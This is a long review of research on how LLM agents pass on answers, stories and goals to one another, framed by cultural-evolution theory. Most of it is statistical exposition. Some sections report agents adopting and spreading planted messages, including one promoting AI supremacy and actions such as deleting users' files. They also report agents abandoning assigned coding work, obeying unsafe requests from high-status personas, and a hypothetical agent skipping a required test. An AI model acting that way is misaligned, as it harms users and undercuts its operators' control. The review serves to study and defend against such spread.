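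Reversing an answer is useful if the first answer was wrong. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *h* the rate at which the model abandons correct answers, and *b* the rate at which it corrects wrong ones. The change in accuracy is

(1−*a*)*b* − *ah*,

so reconsidering helps only if *b*/*h* is greater than *a*/(1−*a*). In one of the tests, 91.8% of GPT-4o-mini's first answers were correct. When an expert disagreed, it corrected 70.0% of its wrong answers, a gain of 5.7 points, and abandoned 27.7% of its correct ones, a loss of 25.4 points. Although it was much readier to correct an error than to make one, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. When agents are usually right, most chances to change their minds are chances to spread a mistake.

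The number of filler sentences in the main experiment's prompts varied between conditions, so Tang and Lin ran another test without filler, in which the anonymous assistant and the expert gave the same two-sentence argument. The expert label still increased reversals by 4.4 to 5.6 points in GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In four newer models (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5), the increases ranged from 1.2 to 2.4 points. None of these was individually significant, but the pooled effect was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 3.3).

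The tests are good evidence that an expert label can still matter in recent models, but they don't reliably show whether prestige bias is disappearing as models improve. When the assistants gave no argument, GPT-5.6 Terra reversed its answer 6.8 points more often for the expert, about the same as GPT-4o-mini, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly reversed at all. The newer models also answered fewer questions, and their prompts did not present their first answers as something they had just said.

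Information about the expert's reliability changed the effect. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the expert cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%. Adding a good track record increased reversals in all five models tested with it, though significantly in only two. In experiments with three small open models, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, likewise found that a stated track record influenced answers more than professional status did. This resembles success bias more than prestige bias, although the agents were told about the success rather than observing it themselves.

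### Rank, expertise and status in conversation

The expert label is either present or absent, so it can't capture degrees of standing. *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested 11 open models of up to 32 billion parameters by adding one line to multiple-choice questions. The line stated that a person with one of four levels of expertise thought the answer was, for example, B. On medical questions, the person ranged from a first-year medical student to a board-certified physician.

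One of the models, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 54.3% of the questions in a medical exam dataset correctly without help. A wrong suggestion lowered its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points if it came from a first-year student, 3.3 from a third-year student, 9.3 from a chief resident and 35.6 from a physician. Most of the effect came from the step between chief resident and physician. The model also became more confident when the physician misled it.

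Mammen and colleagues conclude that models built to reason step by step are about as susceptible as others. Their method doesn't establish this, because they read each model's probabilities for the answer letters without letting it write out any reasoning. Two of the reasoning models scored close to chance on the medical exam questions even before anyone offered a suggestion.

Another result suggests that agents may recognise status without a label. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity while it processed correct answers written in the style of a professor and in the style of a school pupil, with no mention of who wrote them. They then subtracted the difference between the two recordings from the model's activity during the main task, which made the model less susceptible to wrong suggestions from people with high-ranking titles. The model therefore seems to represent an expert's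 style and an expert's title in partly the same way. If so, other agents may defer somewhat to an unsigned note from a capable agent that writes like a professor, but nobody has tested this.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had agents role-play conversations between pairs such as a school principal and a teacher, or a head chef and a sous chef. One agent tried to persuade the other, and GPT-5 judged whether it had succeeded. In all six models, persuasion succeeded more often when the persuader had the higher status, by 1.6 to 6.4 points.

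The gap was smaller in larger models of the same family:

| Family | Smaller model | Gap | Larger model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 6.1 points | 70B | 1.6 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7B | 4.7 | 72B | 1.8 |
| Mistral | 7B | 4.1 | 24B | 3.3 |

These differences are consistent in direction but not very precise. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the paper's main results give a gap of 5.9 points, not 4.7. Human annotators agreed with the judge's verdicts on persuasion only about 80% of the time. The study also varied both speakers' sizes together, so it can't show whether a small agent would defer less to a large one.

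The experiment also did not isolate prestige. A principal can discipline a teacher, and a police captain can give a lieutenant orders, so a model that imitates such people may be imitating submission to dominance. The same agents complied with unsafe requests 2.0 to 3.7 points more often when the requester had higher status, which looks more like obedience than learning from an admired expert. High-status personas may also have argued better, because each persuader wrote its own messages after the opening turns.

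When the researchers told GPT-5 to show no authority bias, the gap nearly vanished. But its success rate as a high-status persuader fell from 18.2% to 1.8%, so the instruction had made agents resist almost all persuasion. An operator who wanted agents to judge arguments on their merits would need a more selective remedy.

### When arguments do the work

Agents that appear to defer to a more capable agent may instead be persuaded by its argument. Batra and colleagues had three copies of a model debate 2,400 questions on knowledge, morals and safety. The reasoning in a message had more influence overall than its bare answer, though the balance varied between models. Since all three agents ran on the same model, neither a difference in capability nor a title can explain this result.

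Bad reasoning can also be persuasive. All three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than when each reconsidered alone. Tang and Lin likewise found that adding an argument to the expert's disagreement increased reversals by 12.7 to 35.6 points. GPT-4o-mini wrote these arguments on request, for wrong answers as well as right ones. The increases are rough estimates because the amount of filler also changed, but they are several times larger than the effect of the label.

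An agent's explanation of why it changed its mind does not reliably show which influence was responsible. Batra and colleagues made agents answer immediately after reading their peers' messages. Among the Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answers, 65.4% had already settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning, compared with 22.3% of agents that changed their answers without reading anyone else's. Many of the reasons agents give for following a peer may therefore elaborate on a choice they have already made.

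### Firmness without standing

A title such as Judge can change the behaviour of the agent that holds it as well as the agents that see it. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had two agents discuss which of two texts was better. They took conversations between two "General Public" agents and changed only the second speaker's role, for example to Judge, Leader or Expert. With DeepSeek R1 and one set of 80 text pairs, the agents agreed after their opening turns in 93.8% of cases when both were General Public, and in 87.5% when the second was a Judge. By the fourth turn, the first agent agreed with the second agent's opening verdict in 98.8% of cases, whichever of these two roles the second agent had.

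Choi and colleagues infer that the titled agents held their positions while the ordinary ones were flexible with everybody. This is plausible, but they recorded the titled agent's verdict only at its first turn, so they didn't observe whether it held firm afterwards. The evidence also comes from just two models, and one of them, GPT-4o, often rated the texts equally, which left its partner with no clear position to follow.

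Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used no titles. They ran a naming game like the one in which agents settled on a shared letter, but each population mixed three models of different capability from one family, with eight agents per model and 24 in total. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker picked one of three meaningless five-letter strings, and a randomly chosen listener added it to a memory of the last 20 strings it had heard. The researchers initially filled every agent's memory with the string assigned to its model, so the three models began in complete disagreement.

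The prompt did not identify the speakers, offer a reward or ask the agents to agree. No string was better than another, and no agent could give reasons for its choice. Even so, the most capable model's initial string won most often in all seven model families tested, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini. In populations of Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, the largest model's string won 78% of the games, versus 33% expected by chance. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, no model clearly dominated.

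They attribute this to larger models following the majority of their own memories more strongly. Suppose an agent has heard other strings so often that its own fills only 60% of its memory. Under unbiased copying, it would produce its own string 60% of the time. According to the fitted curves for two strings, the smallest Gemma model produces it 72% of the time and the largest 77%. Because each agent's memory starts out full of one string, this conformist bias makes the larger model repeat its original string for longer, which can look like stubbornness. Each repetition also enters another agent's memory.

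The paper describes the whole population with a replicator equation, the same kind that described payoff bias. Let *x*ₖ be the share of all outputs that use string *k*, and *w*ₖ the strength with which the model that started with that string asserts the majority of its memory. Then

d*x*ₖ/dτ = *x*ₖ(*w*ₖ*x*ₖ − Σₗ *w*ₗ*x*ₗ²),

where the sum runs over all the strings and one unit of τ is roughly the time needed to replace an agent's whole memory. The product *w*ₖ*x*ₖ takes the place of a payoff. A string grows if this product is above the population's average, so being common helps it, and starting with a firm model helps it more.

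The fitted strengths were 3.44 for the largest Gemma 4 model and 2.52 for the smallest. If only these two models take part and *p* is the share of outputs using the larger model's string, the equation becomes

d*p*/dτ = *p*(1−*p*)[3.44*p* − 2.52(1−*p*)].

The bracket is zero at *p* = 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or about 0.42. The larger model's string spreads when its share is above that, so the smaller model's string needs about 58% of the output to win. If every agent in a population of 24 still uses its original string, this takes 14 small agents. The larger model's string has the advantage from an even start, and it won 90% of the games between these two models when agents remembered 20 strings.

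The same bracket can be written as 0.46 + 2.98(2*p*−1), which has the form B + D(2*p*−1) from the model that combined conformity with a preference for one variant. The difference in firmness acts like a content preference of 0.46 for the larger model's string, although no agent has such a preference. Someone who saw only that the string became more common could easily conclude that the agents preferred it, or that they respected the model that introduced it.

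The larger model has influence in this game because of how it responds to its own memory, not because of prestige bias. A listener receives a meaningless string with no name attached, so it cannot favour a capable speaker over a weak one.

The 58% figure is an approximation. The equation assumes that a string always has the strength of the model that started with it, but a large agent that adopts the small model's string will assert it as firmly as its own. When Minegishi and colleagues allowed for this, the equation no longer predicted which string would win. They also estimated the strengths from the same games the equation was meant to explain. The curve for a single agent can't be exact either, since at a strength of 3.44 it gives a probability of 113% when one of two strings fills 80% of the memory. The experimental result that larger models tend to win is much more secure than the threshold.

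It is also unclear why larger models are firmer. The paper conjectures that they are better at picking up patterns from their context, such as repeating the majority of a list. If this is right, the advantage may depend on the task. The naming game involves no evidence, but an agent that has to weigh evidence might need to abandon the pattern in its context.

### From answers to goals

None of these studies tested whether an agent adopts a more capable agent's goals. Tang and Lin measured answers to questions, as did Mammen and colleagues, while Choi and colleagues measured ratings of texts. The persuasion experiment by Vijjini and colleagues measured stated views in a role-play. Their tests with unsafe requests came closer to measuring action, but an agent can carry out one request without adopting the aim behind it. The strings in the naming game had no meaning, so an agent could say one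 without committing itself to anything.

Agents may be harder to persuade to change goals than to switch strings in the naming game, because an agent with a task already has an instruction in its context that competes with any new goal. Nothing in the naming game counted against switching. But often no excerpt settles what goal an agent should pursue, so the agent may have little basis for choosing besides the source's standing.

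An experimenter could use the example of the bug-fixing agent and its cost-cutting colleague to check for prestige bias directly. Many bug-fixing agents would receive the same note about the colleague's aim, attributed to a more capable model, a less capable one or nobody. The note should describe the aim without asking anyone to share it, because an agent trained to obey an orchestrating agent might follow a request just because it was asked. If the agents have a prestige bias, attributing the note to the more capable model should lead more of them to skip the expensive test and save the aim for later sessions. To test for spillover, the experimenter could describe the colleague as outstanding at something unrelated to costs, such as translation.

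A further condition could show an agent how others treat the source, which is the central cue in Henrich and Gil-White's account. All of these experiments with AI agents left that cue out and described the source's rank, expertise or record instead. A project log could provide it by recording whose proposals the group had adopted. Such a log might also give an agent prestige for being firm. If a capable agent's proposals usually prevail because it holds to them longest, an agent that later reads the log will see only that the others kept deferring to the capable agent.

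## Content bias and change in transmission

Content bias is a preference for a variant because of its meaning or function, so a learner can have it without knowing who holds the variant or how common it is. In the simplest recursion, B is the strength of this bias. The preferred variant need not be the most useful one. For example, a rumour that a butcher's sausages poisoned a child may spread further than his opening hours, although more people need to know the hours.

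### What people keep when they retell a story

Psychologists often study content bias with transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One participant reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and the researchers record which details survive. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) repeated five such studies, first done with people, using a language model.

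When people retold a story about a girl flying to Australia, they kept negative events, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, more often than positive ones, such as a move to business class. Social information, such as a student's affair with a professor, survived better than details about the weather or the student oversleeping. Gossip about intense relationships survived no better than other social information. People who passed on advice about a running shoe tended to keep the warning that its straps could cause sprained ankles. When people retold invented creation myths, they favoured negative and social details, along with biologically impossible ones, such as hairs that turn into spiders.

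The spiders fit a broader hypothesis about minimally counterintuitive ideas, which break one or two basic expectations and respect the rest. A statue that hears prayers, for example, is odd enough to be memorable, but people can still reason about it because it hears as a person does. The myth experiment supports only part of this hypothesis, since its impossible details all concerned living things.

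The usual explanation for these preferences is evolutionary. Overlooking a threat generally does more harm than overlooking good news, and people who kept track of their neighbours' relationships did better in their groups. But memory isn't the only influence on what people pass on. In a chain about a married couple, details that fitted gender stereotypes survived better overall, although details that broke them survived better in the early steps. Later research traced the preference for stereotypes to what people wanted to communicate, so someone may remember a surprising detail and still leave it out.

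Retellers also changed details. In the flight story, a man takes an old woman's bag, and he could be helping her or robbing her. Most retellings made him a thief. The original did not, so retellers must have added this detail themselves rather than chosen it over a rival version they had heard.

### Choosing among variants or rebuilding them

The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that this kind of change is central to culture. A resident who hears a recipe remembers fragments of it and rebuilds the rest from what she already knows about cooking. If most people fill the gaps in the same way, their versions drift towards a form that the mind finds easy, which Sperber calls an attractor. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) explain in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* that the theory predicts versions with very different starting points will end up alike. A recipe could therefore stay recognisable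 for generations even though nobody copies it accurately. Sperber, Nicolas Claidière and other defenders of cultural attraction object that models of selective copying neglect this source of stability.

The difference is easy to express in the notation used so far. Suppose that in each round a fraction μA of the people who would have taken up a rival variant rebuild it as variant A, and a fraction μB of those who would have taken up A rebuild it as the rival. Then

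p′ = p + μA(1−p) − μBp.

| | Selection by content | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in A's share per round | Bp(1−p) | μA(1−p) − μBp |
| If nobody holds A | No change | A appears and reaches μA |
| Where A's share comes to rest | 100% for any positive B | μA/(μA+μB) |

Selection needs somebody to copy, so it is slow when a variant is rare. With B = 0.2, a variant held by one person in a thousand reaches only about 1.3% after 14 rounds. Transformation is fastest when the variant is furthest below its resting point, because each round closes the same fraction of the gap, μA + μB. With μA = 0.04 and μB = 0.01, a variant that starts at one in a thousand reaches 41% after 14 rounds and settles at 80%. (The rule for wording on the agents' wiki has the same form, with its two floors as μA and μB.)

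In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) replied that attraction doesn't rule out selection. They modelled a belief that can take any value between two extremes, each of which is an attractor. If the pull of the attractors is much stronger than selection, people quickly rebuild every intermediate version as one extreme or the other. The population then contains two distinct variants, as the simple models assume, and even a weak preference determines which one wins. On this account, strong attractors make the simple models more accurate. Henrich and Boyd also showed that a population can preserve a variant faithfully even when individuals copy it badly.

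Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The Role of Attraction in Cultural Evolution*, objected that this model treats attraction as deterministic, with each version always moving to the same attractor. They see attraction as probabilistic, so some people who hear one form will rebuild it as the other. The outcome then depends on both selection and attraction.

When both forces are weak, their effects roughly add up, so the recursion can show how much the rate of crossing matters. Let B = 0.05, and let equal fractions of people cross between the two attractors in each direction. If 0.1% cross per round, the preferred variant settles at 98%. If 5% cross, it settles at 62%, not far from the 50% it would have without any preference. Henrich and Boyd's reply therefore answers the claim that inaccurate copying makes selection irrelevant, but whether selection dominates in a particular case depends on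 how often retelling moves an idea from one attractor to another, which has to be measured.

### A language model retells the same stories

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran the first such test on a language model, using the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then gave it its own summary with the same request, and continued for three steps. They ran five of these chains for each of the five experiments.

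| Experiment | What the model favoured | Compared with | Difference in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Married couple | Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that break them | 6 points |
| Flight to Australia | Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Flight to Australia | Negative readings of ambiguous details | Other readings | 18 |
| Student life | Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
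| Product advice | Threats | Other statements | 52 |
| Product advice | Negative statements that were not threats | Neutral statements | 7 |
| Creation myths | Negative, social and biologically impossible details | Other details | 8 |

ChatGPT's biases ran in the same direction as people's every time, but it differed in keeping gossip better than other social information and in favouring stereotypes from the first step. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's biases to its training text, which people wrote and preserved under the influence of their own biases.

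The experiments are better evidence about how ChatGPT summarises stories than about how stories spread. Most of the change happened in the first summary, and the story was largely stable after that. ChatGPT also never had to choose between two stories. Most of the experiments used only one story, so the model's strong preference for social information, for instance, might partly reflect how that one student's story was written.

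### Where fifty retellings lead

Perez and colleagues looked for attractors directly. They ran 1,800 chains of 50 steps, using six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks. Agents had to rephrase the text they received, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. The researchers tracked four properties of each text:

- toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language
- positivity of tone
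- difficulty, estimated from the length of sentences and the share of difficult words
- length in characters

For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line that predicts the final value from the initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves every text towards an attractor at I/(1−s), whose strength is 1−s. Suppose that texts with an initial toxicity of 0 end at 0.3 on average and texts with an initial toxicity of 1 end at 0.5. Then I is 0.3 and s is 0.2, so the attractor is at 0.375 and has a strength of 0.8. This is the transformation formula with I in place of μA and s in place of 1 − μA − μB, except that one application of the line covers the whole chain.

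The task greatly affected how strongly texts were drawn towards a fixed form. The attraction was strongest when agents continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it, and weakest when they rephrased it. Part of this difference is expected, since an agent that continues a story can pass on a text containing little of the original. But Perez and colleagues also compared instructions that differed only in how much freedom they allowed, and more freedom again produced stronger attraction. An agent with a loosely described job may therefore distort what it passes on more than one told to relay a message faithfully.

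Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell close to zero. Texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and longer with GPT-4o-mini. Testing only one step can be misleading. When agents took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's writing was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic.

Perez and colleagues found an attractor in every combination, but this means little because any slope between 0 and 1 counts as one. The differences in strength are more informative. A single straight line also can't represent two attractors, and with each Llama model the positivity of the texts split into two clusters. This resembles the case in Henrich and Boyd's reply where a preference could decide between two stable forms.

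### What survived a hundred relays

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran longer chains with a newer model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated each chain 100 times. At each of a chain's 100 steps, an agent received a text and had to share its important parts with the next agent.

The starting text was an invented news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 pieces of information marked. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps. The article shrank from 195 words to about 50. The city's name always survived, as did about a third of the dates, but quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" typically disappeared within one to three steps.

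If agents treat each other's aims in the same way, they may drop the conditions on an aim before they drop the aim itself. A note that says "keep costs low unless a release is due" could become "keep costs low" after a few relays. This is an inference, because the article contained no aims.

The clearest attractor was a moderate level of certainty. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 10-point certainty scale and all ended near 4.4, as tentative texts became more confident and overconfident ones less so. Selection among the ten versions can't have caused this, because each chain contained only one of them.

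Another experiment comes closer to showing selection. Four arguments about a housing plan, or about a controversial speaker at a university, were passed along the chains either together or separately. For each issue, the researchers had classed two arguments as strong and two as weak, based on how persuasive people tend to find them. When the arguments were passed along together, 25% of the key points in the strong ones survived, compared with 14% in the weak ones. When they were passed along separately, the gap was small for housing and slightly reversed for the speaker.

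This makes sense if arguments compete for room in a shrinking message, much as a content preference matters only to learners who encounter both variants. The argument that denser housing reduces emissions kept 34% of its points when it appeared alone and 14% when it appeared with other arguments, while the free-speech argument kept 18% alone and 27% with others. On average, competition lowered the share of points kept by 15 percentage points for weak arguments and three for strong ones, but with only eight arguments this difference is not statistically significant. Arguments for and against each proposal survived about equally well.

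Some emotions survived transmission more often than others. Ghafouri and Ferrara passed five posts about a change of job along chains, each post written to express one emotion, and had a language model classify the results. Anxiety, anger and joy remained the main emotion in 89% to 96% of chains, hope in 32% and disgust in 4%. In most chains that began with the disgusted post, it came to sound hopeful. The three negative posts also became more neutral in tone.

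The same model could show both this result and ChatGPT's preference for negative events, because a summary can keep a bad event and describe it calmly. The results might equally differ because of the models or the instructions. Changing the audience alone had a large effect on Gemini. When the researchers asked for a final version for a human reader, the share of anxious posts that still sounded mainly anxious fell from 96% to 27%. A content bias measured in messages between agents may therefore not hold for what agents tell people.

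### Messages that ask to be passed on

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing goals in *Mind Viruses*. They call an idea or goal a "mind virus" if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on, and they studied mind viruses in two settings.

In the first setting, six agents worked as a team on a coding project for 30 turns each. One was instructed to promote a cause and could only send direct messages. The causes were whale protection, AI welfare, the dominance of one country, and AI supremacy over people. At the end, a language model scored the other agents' memory files from 0 to 3, and only agents whose files clearly advocated the cause counted as adopters.

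The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. Each agent could edit one file that the system included in its standing instructions at the start of every session. An agent carrying the message met a new agent, and each had ten turns. The program then erased their contexts but kept their files, and any agent that had adopted the message went on to meet others. The researchers tested the same causes, along with four actions that ranged from leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files.

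Harmful messages generally spread less well than benign ones. Agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 took up the benign causes but neither of the harmful ones, while agents on Gemini 3 Flash took up both kinds. This looks like a content bias, since the cause was what changed. But the comparison is rough because the researchers had refined the benign messages on both models and the harmful ones only on Gemini, after attempts on Haiku had failed. The results also don't provide a value for B, because no agent had to choose between two causes.

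The bias did not apply to all harmful content. All four actions spread among Haiku agents because the messages presented them as useful. An agent that judges a message by its content can only judge that content as it understands it. For one of the actions, running an installation script from an unknown source, some agents inspected the script first.

The most capable models usually resisted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to the actions. Even when the message was already in its own instructions, it deleted the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, though less so when its standing instructions were otherwise empty. GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, but in the chain it was about as susceptible to the actions as Haiku, a much smaller model.

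Where an agent stored the message affected its spread. In the tests with actions, 88% of adopters put it in the file that was part of their standing instructions, and they passed it on in 55% of meetings. The rest put it in other files and passed it on in only 17% of meetings, mostly because they never tried. For a message to keep spreading, each adopter must pass it to more than one agent on average, which takes two meetings at the 55% rate and six at the 17% rate.

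A short warning stopped the actions from spreading. The researchers added a paragraph to agents' standing instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass it on. They then tried more than 150 new messages on warned Haiku agents, and none got further than the first agent. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the other agent to remove the message from its files.

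The warning worked because it described the one feature all these messages shared, an explicit request to pass them on. It would presumably be less effective against an aim that spreads without such a request, for instance in a useful file that other agents copy. Papadopoulos and colleagues say they can't rule out that subtler messages would get past the warning.

Agents with no task or defined role were the easiest to convince. Agents with tasks spread the message less, mainly because they focused on their project files and forgot about it. Agents were more suspicious when they believed they were on a social network. On a simulated social network, the researchers could not get messages to spread by persuasion alone.

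They also searched about 700,000 posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found some 2,000 meant to start this kind of spread. Almost all the follow-up posts came from a few accounts, and reposting usually stopped soon after those accounts did. A mock religion called Crustafarianism lasted slightly longer, possibly because people took an interest in it.

In the successful cases, agents did more than copy words. Agents in the chain saved an instruction and acted on it in later sessions after losing their context, so they had adopted a goal at the level of saved memory. In the coding team, some Gemini agents abandoned their assigned work to promote AI supremacy. But most agents in the chain had nothing else to do, and an agent that reads an aim in its own standing instructions may follow it because it believes the aim came from its operator. The clearest sign of adoption is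 that an agent chooses to write the message into its standing instructions when it has only just encountered it.

### What changed as the messages spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues asked adopters questions to find out whether they still supported the message's original cause. In some chains, the answers showed less and less support, but the message spread as well as before.

One message about American dominance turned into concern for the computer systems the agents ran on. Another message, a call for AI rights, became a moral practice of treating the next agent one meets as real, and no longer included rights. The researchers attribute such changes partly to paraphrasing, which moved messages towards forms agents found more acceptable, and partly to mixing with the agents' default instructions. Messages that agents copied word for word changed much less. Counting only how many agents passed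 on a message would therefore overestimate how far its original goal had spread.

Some themes recurred whatever the cause. Papadopoulos and colleagues checked how often six of these themes appeared in newly written messages and in messages that had already spread well. To see whether their request had suggested the themes, they also collected messages written in response to a reworded request that left out, for example, any mention of agents losing their context.

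| Theme | Newly written | Newly written, reworded request | Had spread well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 53% | 99% |
| "Protocols" and establishing order | 85% | 99% | 93% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 86% | 85% | 79% |
| Imitation technical language | 36% | 75% | 45% |
| Resonance, echoes and waves | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| A coming convergence or unity | 50% | 45% | 14% |

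A theme that recurs whatever the message is about looks like an attractor, because different starting points lead to the same form. Nearly every message that spread well mentioned consciousness or persistence, even though the topics included whales, German dominance and a cryptocurrency. If selection were the main cause, the theme should have been much rarer in new messages, but it was already in 96% of them, so selection could have added almost nothing. In the formula, a theme that no earlier message contained can come from μA(1−p) but not from Bp(1−p).

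Papadopoulos and colleagues likewise trace the themes largely to the model that wrote the messages, Kimi K2.5. Most other models they tried produced similar themes, but Llama 3.3 did not. The setting explains some of the pattern, since persistence is an obvious subject for a message that must survive the loss of context. Rewording the request cut the share of messages about persistence to 53%, which is still high.

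Selection may have played a smaller part. Removing the themes from existing messages generally made them spread less well, especially the harmful ones. Some messages spread well without the themes, so the themes are not essential. The theme of convergence appeared in half of the new messages but only 14% of the successful ones, so it may have hindered spread.

These figures mainly describe what a model writes when asked for a message that will spread. They don't show that agents would add talk of consciousness to an ordinary goal as they relayed it. An experimenter could test that by starting chains with such a goal, like keeping computing costs low, and checking whether the theme appears. If it did, deleting every message that contained it would reduce the theme's share to zero, but the share would return to μA in the next round.

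## Copying one's own kind

A learner with an own-kind bias gives more weight to sources from her own group. For an AI agent, the group might be all AI systems, or only models of the same family, such as Meta's Llama models. According to cultural evolution theory, people might have such a bias because similar people's choices are more likely to suit the learner, and because people who share expectations deal with each other more easily.

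### Similar situations and shared expectations

Suppose that half of a community can't digest milk, and that nine in ten residents in each half have found the diet that suits them. A newcomer who can't digest milk gets the right diet half the time if she copies a random resident, and 90% of the time if she copies someone with the same problem. If she relies on an outward sign that identifies such people correctly 80% of the time, she gets the right diet 74% of the time. Copying one's own kind has no such advantage when the same method works for everybody, as it might for sharpening knives.

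The second reason comes from McElreath, Boyd and Richerson (2003), in *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers*. In their model, people meet in pairs and follow one of two norms, for example about whether guests should bring food. Each person earns 1+d if the two norms match and 1 if they don't, and learners copy people who earn more than average. If people meet at random and d is small, the share of one norm changes roughly as

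p′ = p + dp(1−p)(2p−1).

This is the conformist recursion with d in place of D, although nobody in the model counts how many people hold each norm. People with the more common norm earn more because they find more partners who share it.

Everyone also has a visible marker, such as a dialect or style of dress, which has no effect on payoffs. People can't see a stranger's norm, but they prefer partners with their own marker. If e is the chance that they meet someone at random instead, and R is the correlation between marker and norm, the majority's advantage is multiplied by 1 − (1−e)R². With e = 0.25 and R = 0.8, it falls by about half, because people with the rarer norm can find one another.

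A marker can become informative just because groups mix. Suppose that 90% of one group and 10% of another have a given norm, that the same percentages have a given marker, and that the two traits are unrelated within each group. Knowing a neighbour's marker then doesn't help predict their norm. If the two groups merge completely, 82% of people have both traits or neither, so the marker now predicts the norm quite well. Selective meeting then strengthens the link, while learning the norm from one person and the marker from another weakens it.

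In the simulations, groups with stable differences in norms usually ended up with different markers, unless people often learned norms and markers separately or met too much at random. McElreath and colleagues argue that such markers help people coordinate but can't sustain altruism by themselves. A cheat can wear a generous group's marker and take the benefits without giving anything, but when people are trying to coordinate, nobody gains by misleading a partner about which norm to expect.

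In this model, markers influence whom people meet, and people choose whom to copy based on payoff. The model doesn't include a bias towards copying people who share one's marker, but the mixed population shows why such a bias could help. A newcomer who deals only with people who share her marker matches her partner's norm 50% of the time if she copied a random resident, and 70% of the time if she copied someone with her marker.

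### Seven peers who are all wrong

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether group labels change how readily a language model follows a majority. The study used 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and nine tasks, which ranged from comparing the lengths of lines drawn in text to science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again in a fresh context, along with the answers of seven scripted peers, who all chose the same wrong option and gave no reasons.

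Without group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer in 13.3% of trials. In the other conditions, the model read one sentence stating its group, and each peer's answer carried a group label. The models switched in 16.7% of trials when the majority came from their own group and in 7.6% when it came from the other group. The researchers ran every condition twice, once with instructions to give only an answer and once to reason first.

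| Groups | Own-group majority, answer only | Other-group majority, answer only | Own-group majority, with reasoning | Other-group majority, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue and green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% | 8.1% | 7.4% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% | 8.1% | 5.6% |

Human majorities were an exception, since 11.8% does not differ significantly from 13.3%. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may not discount human opinions as they do others because they are trained to take human input seriously. Alternatively, the models may have assumed that the unlabelled "participants" were human, which would make the two conditions much the same.

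Conformity to a majority from the model's own family rose from 13.3% to 16.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Ten of the 12 models showed an increase. The smallest Llama model conformed far more than any other without labels, and it conformed less under every label. The overall increase is significant if that model is excluded, but excluding it after seeing the results provides only weak support. The direct comparison between the two kinds of majority is stronger evidence. Models followed their own family 9.5 percentage points more often than they followed GPT (95% confidence interval 6.8 to 12.1). However, GPT was the other family in every trial, so part of that gap may reflect what the models have learned about GPT in particular.

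The gap was widest for the meaningless colours. The models seem to respond to the group boundary itself, a pattern they could have picked up from human writing. If they had been judging whose situation resembled their own, real families should have mattered more than blue and green. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences such as "We are…". They found that nearly all base models, which have had no further training as assistants, favoured their own group and disparaged others.

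Agents may also supply the labels themselves. Soffer and colleagues point out that the agents involved in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, called themselves "the swarm" and "the collective".

People respond to group membership much more strongly than language models do. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, repeated Asch's experiment with group identities. According to *Abrams et al (1990)*, a teaching page about the study, 50 psychology students took part, and the three confederates posed as students of either psychology or ancient history. Soffer and colleagues report conformity of 58% with the students' own group and 8% with the other, a gap of 50 points, compared with nine for the language models. They also give a neutral baseline of 32%, which probably comes from Asch, because all four conditions listed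 on the teaching page specify a group.

### A correct ally and a chance to think

In Asch's experiments, a single person who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested this with models by having one of the seven peers answer correctly. Without labels, average conformity stayed nearly the same, at 14.1%.

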